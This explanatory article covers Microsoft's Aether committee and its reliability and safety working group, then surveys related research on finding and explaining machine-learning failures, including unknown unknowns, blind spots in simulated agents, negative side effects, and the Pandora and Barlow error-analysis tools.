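# Microsoft's Aether working group on AI reliability and safety, and the research connected to it

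## The Aether Committee and its working group on reliability and safety

Aether, short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research, is a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership on the problems and opportunities of artificial intelligence. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who later became the company's chief scientific officer, founded it in 2016, and Horvitz has chaired it. Its members come from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy teams across the company. The committee did much of its work in working groups, each on a single topic. One of these dealt with the reliability and safety of AI systems, including whether they do what their builders intended and what happens in situations their builders did not expect.

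Little about that group is public. Over the same years, researchers at Microsoft, including Ece Kamar, Besmira Nushi and Horvitz, published research on how AI systems fail, and the company used parts of it in its tools and internal rules. The public record does not support treating all of this work as the group's output, though it does support some weaker claims.

### Founding, and the move to an advisory role

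Microsoft's documents date Aether to 2016, but some accounts give 2017. The *Aether Committee* page of Eric Horvitz's website lists 2016 as the founding year and 2017 as the committee's "first year". The likely explanation is that Smith and Horvitz set up the committee in 2016 and its regular work began in 2017.

Microsoft's 2020 fact sheet *Our approach to responsible AI* has the fullest public list of the working groups. Besides reliability and safety, the groups covered sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, making a system's reasoning intelligible, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Experts in each field co-chaired the groups, which studied new problems, built tools, wrote down good practice and advised product teams.

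The group on sensitive uses is the best documented. In 2017 it proposed criteria for deciding which AI products needed a special review before release. A product needed one if its use or misuse had a significant probability of causing serious physical or psychological injury, damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities (such as access to credit or a job), or restricting human rights. A review committee then studied the case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. It could also delay a release. New or difficult cases went to the main Aether Committee. If a question remained open, Aether took it to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

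In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead. The new office took over the Sensitive Uses reviews, which had been in Aether for about two years and were the only part of it that could demonstrably stop or slow projects. The office also worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI. According to Microsoft, the office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive cases, and helps shape public policy. Aether continued to advise on questions that no rule yet covered.

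### What is public about the reliability and safety group

The group shared its name with one of Microsoft's six principles for AI. The other five are fairness, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft drafted its first principles in 2016 and, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, formally adopted the present ones in 2018. Under the reliability and safety principle, AI systems should perform reliably and safely. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published policies, paraphrases this on its page *Reliability and Safety Principle* as behaving as designed and responding safely to unanticipated conditions.

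Searches turn up very little about the reliability and safety group beyond its name, with no charter, named chair, list of members or biography identifying anyone as part of it. Slightly more information is available about other parts of Aether, mostly from biographies of individuals. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a Microsoft researcher, co-chairs the group on transparency, according to Wikipedia's *Jennifer Wortman Vaughan*. Microsoft's staff profile *Dean Carignan* identifies Carignan as Aether's chief of staff, and Masters of Scale's speaker biography *Sarah Bird* lists Bird, who leads Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, as a member of the committee.

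The evidence linking published research to the group is therefore indirect, and some of it is stronger than the rest. The strongest is the 2020 fact sheet, in which Microsoft credits Aether's working groups with organising, planning, engineering and fielding several tools. These include Error Terrain Analysis, which helps developers find the kinds of input on which a model errs most. The fact sheet is the company's own statement, from the time, that Aether groups did engineering work on failure. But Microsoft credits the groups collectively and does not match tools to groups, so attributing Error Terrain Analysis to the reliability and safety group is only a reasonable guess based on its subject. Nushi's staff profile at Microsoft is another reason for caution. It credits a tool called Error Analysis to earlier research on explaining failures and to partners in two product divisions, Azure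 Machine Learning and Mixed Reality, without mentioning Aether, though it names Aether as a collaborator on some later tools.

Weaker evidence comes from a review of a year's research that Aether compiled and Microsoft published in early 2022. It lists six papers under the heading "Reliability and safety", on subjects from the unintended side effects of AI systems to methods for telling causes from correlations. An editor's note says that every paper in the review has at least some authors who take part in Aether, but that the research "expands beyond" the committee and includes work from across Microsoft and from outside it. The review also groups papers by theme, not by who did the work. It places a paper on errors in how a model represents the world, and another on updates that disrupt a system's users, under human-AI collaboration, although both would suit a reliability group just as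 well. The list shows what Aether thought relevant to reliability in 2022, but not that the working group commissioned or carried out any of the six papers.

Authorship alone is even weaker evidence that a paper is Aether work. Microsoft has described Kamar as a technical advisor to Aether, and her Microsoft profile lists the same role, but neither places her in a working group. Nushi's profile lists no Aether role. Scientists who advise a committee also continue their ordinary research, so Kamar's papers are not Aether papers simply because she wrote them. As an advisor, though, she was in a position to tell the committee what she had learned about how models fail.

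### Aether after 2019

Aether's advisory work included larger studies. In a 2019 project, it looked for technical ways to certify where a photo or video came from and whether anyone had altered it, as AI was making fakes easier to produce. The project led to Project Origin, a collaboration with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which now has over 100 member companies and maintains a standard for such certificates.

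Aether's Laser studies deal more directly with reliability. In each one, experts from several parts of the company spend weeks or months on one new technology. They examine what the system can do and where its behaviour might cause harm, and they recommend safeguards and further research. The results go to senior leadership. Aether commissioned Laser studies of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code, and of GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, before either was generally available. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the product teams received guidance months before release. Kamar and colleagues also worked with GPT-4 before its release, but her Microsoft profile does not link that work to the Laser study.

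In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which caused some confusion about who at the company still worked on AI ethics. Mackie (2023), in *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, reported that Crampton largely confirmed the news, saying that seven people had lost their jobs and most of the team had moved to other parts of Microsoft. She defended the decision as an effort to find the most effective structure for spreading responsible AI practices through the company. Aether was separate from Ethics and Society and continued after that team was eliminated.

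Aether has nonetheless become harder to find in Microsoft's accounts of itself. Microsoft's 2025 transparency report still named Aether as part of the company's responsible AI community, alongside Microsoft Research, the responsible AI engineers and the "red team" that attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses. The main text of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) does not mention Aether. It instead names the Office of Responsible AI and a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, which meets every quarter.

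Microsoft has not announced that Aether has closed, and the committee's omission from a report is weak evidence that it has. However, in 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies program to examine new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, and to give product teams early guidance on risks that formal policy does not yet cover. This role is very close to the one Aether kept for itself in 2019.

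### Whether an internal committee can hold a company to anything

Aether's advice does not bind the people who receive it, and outsiders cannot check it because they never see it. ConductAtlas' *Aether Committee* similarly describes the commitments in Microsoft's wider responsible AI framework as voluntary, with no legally enforceable rights for individual users.

According to Eric Horvitz's website, reviews by the Sensitive Uses committee led Microsoft to decline some sales and place limits on others. If so, Microsoft gave up business because of the reviews, which is evidence against the charge of powerlessness. But the example comes from the only group with a formal review process, and the Office of Responsible AI has been responsible for that process since 2019. There is no similar public example for reliability and safety.

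Outsiders have little information with which to check the refusals. Horvitz's page does not name the customers or give the number of refusals. In newer figures, Microsoft reports that the Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026, but these totals don't show how many were refused.

### What a single accuracy score can hide

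The principle "perform reliably and safely" is too short to specify how to test a system against it. The usual test is a score, and much of the research connected to Aether starts from the flaws in that score.

Suppose a team wants a program that can tell from a photo whether a mole is cancerous. The team collects photos that doctors have already diagnosed and uses most of them as training data. An algorithm uses these to adjust the program, called a model, until its answers match the diagnoses as closely as possible, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The remaining photos are the test data. The model has not seen them, so they give some idea of how it will do on new patients. Its error rate is the share of test photos it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

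In the 2022 review Microsoft used this very case to show how an average can mislead. An update to such a system might raise its accuracy overall and yet make it much worse on moles on the face. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Test photos | Errors, old model | Errors, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Moles on the body (900) | 36 (4%) | 9 (1%) |
| Moles on the face (100) | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
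| All (1,000) | 46 (4.6%) | 39 (3.9%) |

The update improves the overall score but triples the risk of a wrong answer for a patient with a mole on the face. The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by group size, so for the updated model it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the overall rate. If facial moles made up one photo in a hundred, the model could get every one wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

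A group of this kind, whose members share some feature, is called a cohort, and reporting results separately for each cohort is called disaggregated evaluation. It helps only if someone has thought of the right cohorts and the test data contain enough examples of each. A team that collected no photos of faces would see no problem in either column. Crampton told ITPro, in *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* (Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016), that the underlying problem is that training data can be a poor match for the conditions in which people use the system. She thought a more diverse team of builders would be more likely to notice the mismatch.

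A model's confidence does not always warn of a mistake. Most models attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that should reflect the chance that the answer is right. If the number is reliable, about 90 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 will be correct, and a doctor can save time by checking only low-confidence answers. But the model learns its confidence from the same training data as its answers. If those data contained few facial moles, or only harmless ones, the model may classify a cancerous mole as harmless with a confidence of 0.97, and the doctor will not check it.

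## Finding errors that a model makes with confidence, 2016 to 2021

Researchers call a case that a model gets wrong with low confidence a known unknown, because the low confidence serves as a warning. A case that it gets wrong with high confidence is an unknown unknown. For example, a model might label a cancerous mole benign with high confidence, so the doctor does not check it.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the example of a model that sorts photos of cats and dogs to show how such errors arise. Suppose every dog in the training data is black and every cat is white or brown. The model could learn to use whiskers or the shape of the nose, but colour is enough to separate the two animals, so it may learn colour alone. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, because the dog's colour matches the cats in its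 training data. The confidence comes from the same faulty rule as the label, so it doesn't reveal the error, and someone has to look at the photo to find it.

### Searching a classifier's confident answers

Nobody can look at every photo, so people have to choose which confident answers to check. Earlier researchers had paid people to look for such errors unaided. Himabindu Lakkaraju, then at Stanford, and her colleagues offered the first algorithm for finding them. Lakkaraju did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research. Kamar and Horvitz were among her co-authors, but the paper does not mention Aether.

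The method needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. It does not need the training data, which the user of a commercial system rarely has. The user picks a critical class, meaning an answer that is costly when wrong, and a confidence threshold. The search covers every test item to which the model gives that answer with confidence above the threshold. An "oracle", in practice a person, can supply the true label of any item, but only for a fixed number of items. Checking item *x* earns a utility of

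u(x) = 1[true label ≠ critical class] − γ × cost(x)

The first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The labelling cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. In the experiments γ was 0.2 and every photo had a labelling cost of 1, so a query scored 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 if it didn't. For text, the cost rose from 0 for the shortest item to 1 for the longest.

The search assumes that unknown unknowns cluster, as the white dogs do, because a gap in the training data affects a whole kind of input. It also assumes that the features available to the search can distinguish that kind of input from others, even though the model did not use those features. If either assumption fails, no algorithm will do better than checking items at random.

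The method begins by sorting the confident answers into groups with short descriptions. A program lists candidate descriptions, each a combination of conditions, such as the hypothetical "white fur and no visible whiskers". A good description has few conditions and covers items that have similar features and confidence scores and differ on both from the items in other groups. The method rates each candidate on these criteria, where a lower rating is better, and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining items relative to its rating, until all items are covered. An engineer can use the descriptions to see what kind of input leads to errors and, for instance, stop the model from answering on it. Kamar, Nushi and Horvitz later developed the description of failures further in a system called Pandora.

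Choosing which group to query next is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide coins between testing machines and playing the one that has paid best. Each group corresponds to a machine. The algorithm first checks one random item from every group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of average utility so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has tried less.

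Standard bandit algorithms are designed for odds that stay the same, but each query here removes an item from its group, so a group can run out of errors. The researchers' algorithm, Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, therefore gives older results less weight as a group shrinks. If a group had 40 items left after an earlier query and has 20 now, the earlier result gets half weight.

The team tested the method on four datasets, and in three of them it had made the gap on purpose:

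- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, with some subgroups of negative sentences missing from the training data.
- 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films, with a similar gap.
- 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in the training data.
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, where the model trained on electronics and then had to judge books.

The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the oracle could label 20% of the items above it. The grouping concentrated the errors. The entropy of the errors, which falls as they gather in fewer groups, was 32–37% lower than after a random reshuffle into groups of the same sizes. On the photos, the groups included white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm kept checking the chihuahuas until none were left, but it checked the white cats less often because the model had trained on white cats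 and got most of them right.

The researchers judged the bandit algorithm by its regret, the utility that a policy loses compared with always choosing the best group. Their algorithm had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, but a standard algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On all four datasets, the complete method also beat simpler searches, which included checking items at random, checking those the model was least confident about, and checking those least like the training data.

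This is good evidence that the method finds clustered errors where they exist. It is weaker evidence that real errors cluster, because removing a whole subgroup from the training data almost guarantees a cluster. The Amazon reviews are the closest to ordinary use, and the new bandit algorithm no longer performed best on them. The search is also limited to items already collected. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law avoid that limit by approximating the model with simple rules and challenging crowd workers to invent cases where those rules fail.

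### Which errors are worth finding

The utility formula scores the tenth white chihuahua as highly as the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this rewards a search for finding the same kind of error repeatedly. The formula also ignores how much a search shows about the extent of a blind spot, and it scores a freak case as highly as one that represents thousands of likely inputs. Most of the first five errors that the best bandit policy found in their photos were tabby cats near a cage.

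Their alternative treats a discovered error as an explanation of the items around it. The utility of a set of queries is

U = Σ c(x) × max sim(x, q)

where the sum runs over all test items *x*, c(x) is the model's confidence on *x*, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between *x* and the closest discovered error *q*. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 on some photo, and the closest known error has a similarity of 0.8 to it. The photo then contributes 0.72. A new error with a similarity of 0.85 raises that to 0.765, a gain of only 0.045. Had there been no similar error before, the gain would have been the full 0.765. The search therefore does better by moving on to a new region.

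This approach assumes that the similarity measure reflects what makes the model fail and that the test items resemble future inputs. Bansal and Weld also give no credit for a correct answer, although it can help mark the edge of a blind spot.

On their versions of the same four datasets, their search achieved 24–46% more coverage utility than the bandit, and 48–74% of what a similar search could achieve if given all the errors in advance. They acknowledge that the comparison with the bandit favours their method, because the bandit was designed for a different goal. The tabby example supports their argument better than the percentages do.

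Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, question what both searches look for. If a model is right 65% of the time when its confidence is 0.65, 35% of those answers are wrong, and finding them only confirms that the confidence is accurate. They argue that a search should look for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies. The white dogs would still qualify, because a model that mislabels nearly all of them at a confidence of 0.97 is wrong far more than 3% of the time.

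They also dispute Bansal and Weld's results. Across 1,000 random samples from each dataset, checking the least confident items earned more coverage utility than the coverage search did. They suggest this is because the coverage utility formula rewards errors *near* confident answers, and the model may have had low confidence in those errors themselves. In their own formula, the reward for an error is log(1/(1 − c)), where *c* is the model's confidence in the wrong answer, so the reward is about 1.0 at a confidence of 0.65 and 3.0 at 0.95. The formula also penalizes leaving test items far from any known error, which keeps the search spread out. In their tests, this search was better than the earlier ones at finding overconfident errors.

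Finding confident errors remained difficult. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) compares four newer methods on image models with planted blind spots, such as zebras that a model fails to recognise as animals. On real photos, the best method had an average discovery rate of 0.48 and the worst had 0.09.

### Agents trained in simulation

Developers often train robots and driving systems in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. If the simulator leaves something out, the system may never learn a distinction that matters in the real world. Kamar, Horvitz and Debadeepta Dey at Microsoft Research studied this problem with Ramya Ramakrishnan and Julie Shah of MIT. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

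Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The agent cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it can learn only one response to both, although it should pull over for the ambulance and keep driving for the car. More simulated driving would not help, and teaching it to pull over would make it stop for every large white car. The researchers therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and train a second model to predict where it is unsafe, so that the agent can get help there. According to MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, some older training methods also used human feedback from real-world runs, but only to change the system's actions.

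A situation, as the agent perceives it, is a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. Suppose ten encounters look identical to the agent, nine with cars and one with an ambulance. If the agent drives on each time, a supervisor watching it will mark nine actions acceptable and one unacceptable. The one unacceptable action makes the situation a blind spot, even though a majority vote would label it safe. Ten acceptable labels would not rule out a blind spot, because the next vehicle could be an ambulance.

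Constant supervision is expensive, so the agent can instead watch an expert and compare the expert's actions with its own. This adds another source of error, because two different actions may both be fine. To combine such labels, the researchers use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which works as follows:

1. It takes the share of "unacceptable" labels in each situation as a first guess at whether the situation is a blind spot.
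2. From the guesses it estimates how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe situations each receive an "unacceptable" label.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability for each situation, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

With invented rates, suppose that 20% of situations are blind spots, and that "unacceptable" labels make up 30% of the labels in blind spots and 5% in safe situations. For a situation with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten, the probability of a blind spot is

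(0.2 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷) / (0.2 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ + 0.8 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 0.86

even though most of the labels point to safety. When a supervisor judges the agent's own actions, the researchers set the 5% to zero, because a truly safe situation never draws an objection.

A classifier then extends these estimates to unlabelled situations. As with the white dogs, this works only if the blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

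The tests used two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch fruit, and the "real" version adds bad fruit that it cannot tell from good. In Flappy Bird, it steers a bird between pipes and cannot tell copper pipes, which it must approach low, from steel ones. The supervisor was also a program, trained on the real version, so the experiments did not test how well people give such feedback. These are the Flappy Bird results with a lenient supervisor, who objects only to seriously bad actions:

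| How the agent learned when to ask for help | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each mismatch | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections of its own actions | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |

Corrections worked best, but the agent still earned far less reward than when it always asked for help. Reviewing the expert's demonstrations made matters worse. The review marked the early moments of the flight as safe, so the agent did not ask for help, flew high and ended up in danger that the demonstrations had never shown.

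Better detection did not always improve behaviour either. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) replaced the perfect expert in Catcher with one whose actions were only acceptable. The more varied demonstrations raised the accuracy of the label-combining step from 48% to 93%. But the method underestimated the frequency of blind spots, the agent asked for help about half as often, and its reward fell from 45 to −10. Estimating that frequency with a third of the labels from a perfect expert recovered much of the lost reward.

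*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) considers people's blind spots as well as those of AI agents. It pairs an agent that has never encountered an ambulance with a driver who handles trucks badly. The method identifies which features the driver uses and the agent ignores. When their actions differ, it attributes the likely error to the agent if such a feature is present, and to the driver if not. One classifier then predicts the agent's blind spots and another predicts the driver's, and control goes to whichever has the lower risk.

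In Catcher and a simulated three-lane highway, the method came close to the best possible hand-off, but it depended on choosing the right features. Trees were green in the simulator and red outside it, so a version that kept every feature treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the driver control. The "driver" was again a program. The method does not cover situations where both sides of the hand-off have a blind spot.

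*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a related method that uses only an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent cannot perceive. In a simulation, the method detects that an agent confuses red and green, and identifies which colour it assumes it is seeing. If the agent also makes many random mistakes, the method must account for them, or it will infer blind spots that do not exist.

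### Side effects of incomplete knowledge

An agent can also do damage while completing its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys research on negative side effects, which are undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car may obey every traffic rule but soak pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house.

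Such effects can occur even when the agent has the right goal. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that refused to move. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would scare the birds away. Developers later added this knowledge.

The survey classifies side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether they are certain or only probable, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they prevent it from finishing its task. Those that do not interfere with the task are usually the hardest to foresee. Being able to observe them is not enough for an agent to prevent them, because a robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches.

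Each remedy in the survey works only under certain conditions:

- **A limited sacrifice.** The agent learns from feedback which effects people dislike and may give up a set amount of performance to avoid them. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the allowance is two, it can choose the least splashy route of up to 22 minutes. Because the task still comes first, this is unsuitable where safety is at stake.
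- **Permission.** The agent changes nothing in its surroundings that might matter unless a person has approved it. In one version it stops work if it cannot avoid a side effect.
- **A penalty for change.** The agent loses reward for moving the world away from a baseline, such as its starting state. This can also discourage harmless or welcome changes.
- **Changes to the surroundings.** A person rearranges the environment so that the agent does less damage, which requires an environment that people can rearrange.

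Researchers had tried most of these ideas only in toy problems, so Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of real incidents. They left open how to trace a side effect to one of several agents working together, and how to keep a fix for one side effect from causing another.

More recently, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that reaches a state missing from its model. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, they give each newly found state the average value of the states the agent already knows, and let it learn from there. They prove that the agent's total loss, compared with the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so after a hundred times as many attempts, the average loss per attempt is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more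 than the average known one. The method also requires the agent to recognize a new state as new, so it would not help the car that mistakes an ambulance for a big white car.

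## Explaining where systems fail and what updates break, 2017 to 2021

Once a team has found some of a system's errors, it has to decide what to repair. This is hard when the system is a chain of models and each works on the output of the one before, because a mistake can start anywhere along the chain. Nushi, then at ETH Zurich, began studying the problem during an internship at Microsoft Research. Her test case was a program that writes captions for photos. It has three components:

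1. The Visual Detector lists words that seem to fit the photo, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. The Language Model builds sentences from those words, without access to the photo, and passes on the 500 most likely.
3. The Caption Reranker compares those sentences with the photo and chooses one.

One of its captions mentioned a blender that was not in the photo. The detector had proposed the word with a low score, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. An engineer cannot tell from the caption which component to improve.

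Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, therefore simulated the repairs. They paid crowd workers to correct the output of one component, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had workers judge the new captions. They used 1,000 photos:

| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% |
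| Language Model | 59.3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Some repairs made captions worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model, which assigns a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person.

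These figures assume perfect repairs, which engineers may not be able to build. The small gain for the language model may also understate the model's importance, because workers only deleted its bad sentences without writing better ones.

### Pandora

Knowing which component to repair still leaves open which photos the system gets wrong. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, built a set of methods called Pandora to answer that, and tried it on the same captioner, reusing the data that crowd workers had supplied for the earlier study. Pandora describes each photo in four ways, which the researchers call views:

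| | Data from crowd workers | Data from the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Objects and activities that a caption should mention, and how many | Objects and activities that the detector reports, and how many |
| **Components** | Quality of each component's output, such as the share of the detector's words that are right | Each component's confidence, including its confidence in the words of the final caption |

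The content views describe when the system fails, and the component views describe how. The crowd data show what an ideal system would know, but people have to supply them. The system data are available while the captioner runs, so they could help warn the user.

Pandora first sorts the photos by the objects in them. It starts with each photo in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced 30 groups, with subjects such as baseball, kitchens and trains. An engineer can then combine groups further, for instance by joining skiing and snowboarding.

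For each cluster, Pandora then trains a decision tree, which uses a short series of questions to predict whether people will find the caption satisfactory. In one tree for the baseball cluster, the caption is usually wrong if the detector reports a kite, and usually good if it reports no kite and fewer than 12 objects.

A tree leaves out features that overlap with ones it has already used, so Pandora also ranks every feature by its mutual information with satisfaction:

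I(F; S) = H(S) − H(S | F)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about whether a caption is satisfactory, and H(S | F) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature *F* is known. If half the captions are satisfactory, H(S) is one bit. A feature that fully determined whether each caption was satisfactory would then score 1, and a feature equally common among satisfactory and unsatisfactory captions would score 0.

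The researchers tested the trees on photos held back from training. The table shows how often each view predicted the workers' verdict correctly:

| View | One tree for all photos | A tree for each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Content, crowd data | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Components, crowd data | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Content, system data | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Components, system data | 67.8% | 78.0% |

For comparison, individual workers agreed with the majority verdict 84.1% of the time. Labeling every caption satisfactory would have been right 57.8% of the time, and the single content trees did only slightly better than that.

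Some of the improvement from clustering does not depend on the trees. Every caption in the crowd-data cluster for vegetables was satisfactory, so perfect prediction there was trivial. In the trains cluster, the content tree was right 77.5% of the time, but calling every caption satisfactory would have been right 77.4% of the time. The trees contributed more in other clusters, such as snowboarding, where the content tree was right 95% of the time and calling every caption satisfactory would have been right 75% of the time.

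The word "cat" ranked among the most informative features in the system data. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the photos, but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these detections were false. The word was mostly a sign that the detector had made a mistake, and an engineer could use it as a warning before knowing the cause.

### Features that nobody has to label

A decision tree can find combinations of conditions that engineers might not think to check. In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast interview, *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi*, Nushi described software that guesses gender from photos. When trained only on photos of celebrities, it made more errors on women with short hair and no eye makeup who were not smiling. But a tree can find such a group only if the photos are labelled for hair, makeup and smiles. Labelling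 all of that by hand is expensive, and people may not label the features the model responds to.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, took the features from a neural network instead. Their method, Barlow, uses an adversarially robust network, which learns to give the right answer even after someone has altered the image slightly to mislead it. Training looks for network settings θ that achieve

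min over θ of E[ max loss(h(x′), y) ]

where the maximum runs over every altered image x′ within a fixed distance of the original, h(x′) is the network's answer and *y* is the true label. In other words, training reduces the average error under the most damaging small change to each image. Earlier researchers had found that the internal features of such networks often correspond to things people can see, which is seldom true of ordinary networks. The robust network only supplies the features, so the model under examination can be a different one.

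Barlow shows people what a feature means by displaying the photos in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it is strong, and versions of the photos altered to exaggerate it. For each class of object, Barlow selects the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure and builds a tree of at most three levels.

The researchers applied Barlow to a standard image classifier and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos. The classifier got 30.9% of the purses wrong. It got 41.8% wrong where a feature that appeared to represent a buckle was weak, and those photos contained 64% of its errors on purses. Its error rate on the other purses works out to about 21%. When the classifier labelled a dog a Rhodesian Ridgeback, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall, but 31.8% of the time if the photo showed no sign of a collar.

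The researchers counted a group of photos as a valid failure mode if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class average and it contained over 20% of the class's errors. With three-level trees, Barlow's top-ranked group met this standard in 90% of classes when they sorted photos into classes by true label, and in 65% when they sorted them by the model's answer. They used the classifier's training photos because ImageNet has about 1,300 of these per class and only 50 for validation. Errors on new photos might fall into different groups.

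In a study at Microsoft, 14 machine learning practitioners each examined failures in two classes. The researchers had chosen the first class for its easily described features and picked the second at random. All 14 could describe the features in at least one class, and ten could in both. One participant said that a feature for seat belts "looks like a hair detector". Participants most often proposed collecting more data as the remedy.

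The Barlow paper is one of the six that Microsoft listed under "Reliability and safety" in the 2022 review.

### Whether the explanations are right

The purse result does not establish that missing buckles cause the errors. Purses without buckles might also be softer, or appear more often in cluttered photos, and either could mislead the model. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and leave causes to later work. A direct test would edit the buckle out of a photo, change nothing else, and see whether the model's answer changes. If the real problem is clutter, adding more photos of purses without buckles may not fix the model.

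The groups also depend on the features and the method that forms them. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) calls Pandora effective but notes that it relies on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups of failures. The paper proposes having people describe failures in their own words, then having developers use these reports to search for similar cases. This can reveal a problem that the recorded features miss, but it takes more manual work, so the paper recommends using automated methods such as Pandora to check what the reports suggest.

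A more serious objection is that people may draw wrong conclusions from the groups. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, criticise the Barlow study for not checking whether the practitioners' explanations were correct. In their own experiment, 15 computer science students looked at sets of 20 photos and described where an object detector seemed to fail, for example when broccoli was on pizza. Two newer tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, had selected some of the sets, and the others contained randomly chosen errors. The researchers then found more photos that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general.

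Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's sets, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for sets of random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fit their photos well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' sets. This is probably because the tools select errors. A set full of missed stop signs in snow looks convincing, but it leaves out the snowy photos in which the detector found the sign. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' sets.

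The experiment was small and did not include Barlow or Pandora. Barlow also calculates the error rate from everything in a group, including the successes, so the 41.8% for purses is a measurement. It is unclear whether "no buckle" accurately describes the group. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing such a description on new examples before acting on it, which here would mean collecting photos of purses without buckles and measuring the error rate again.

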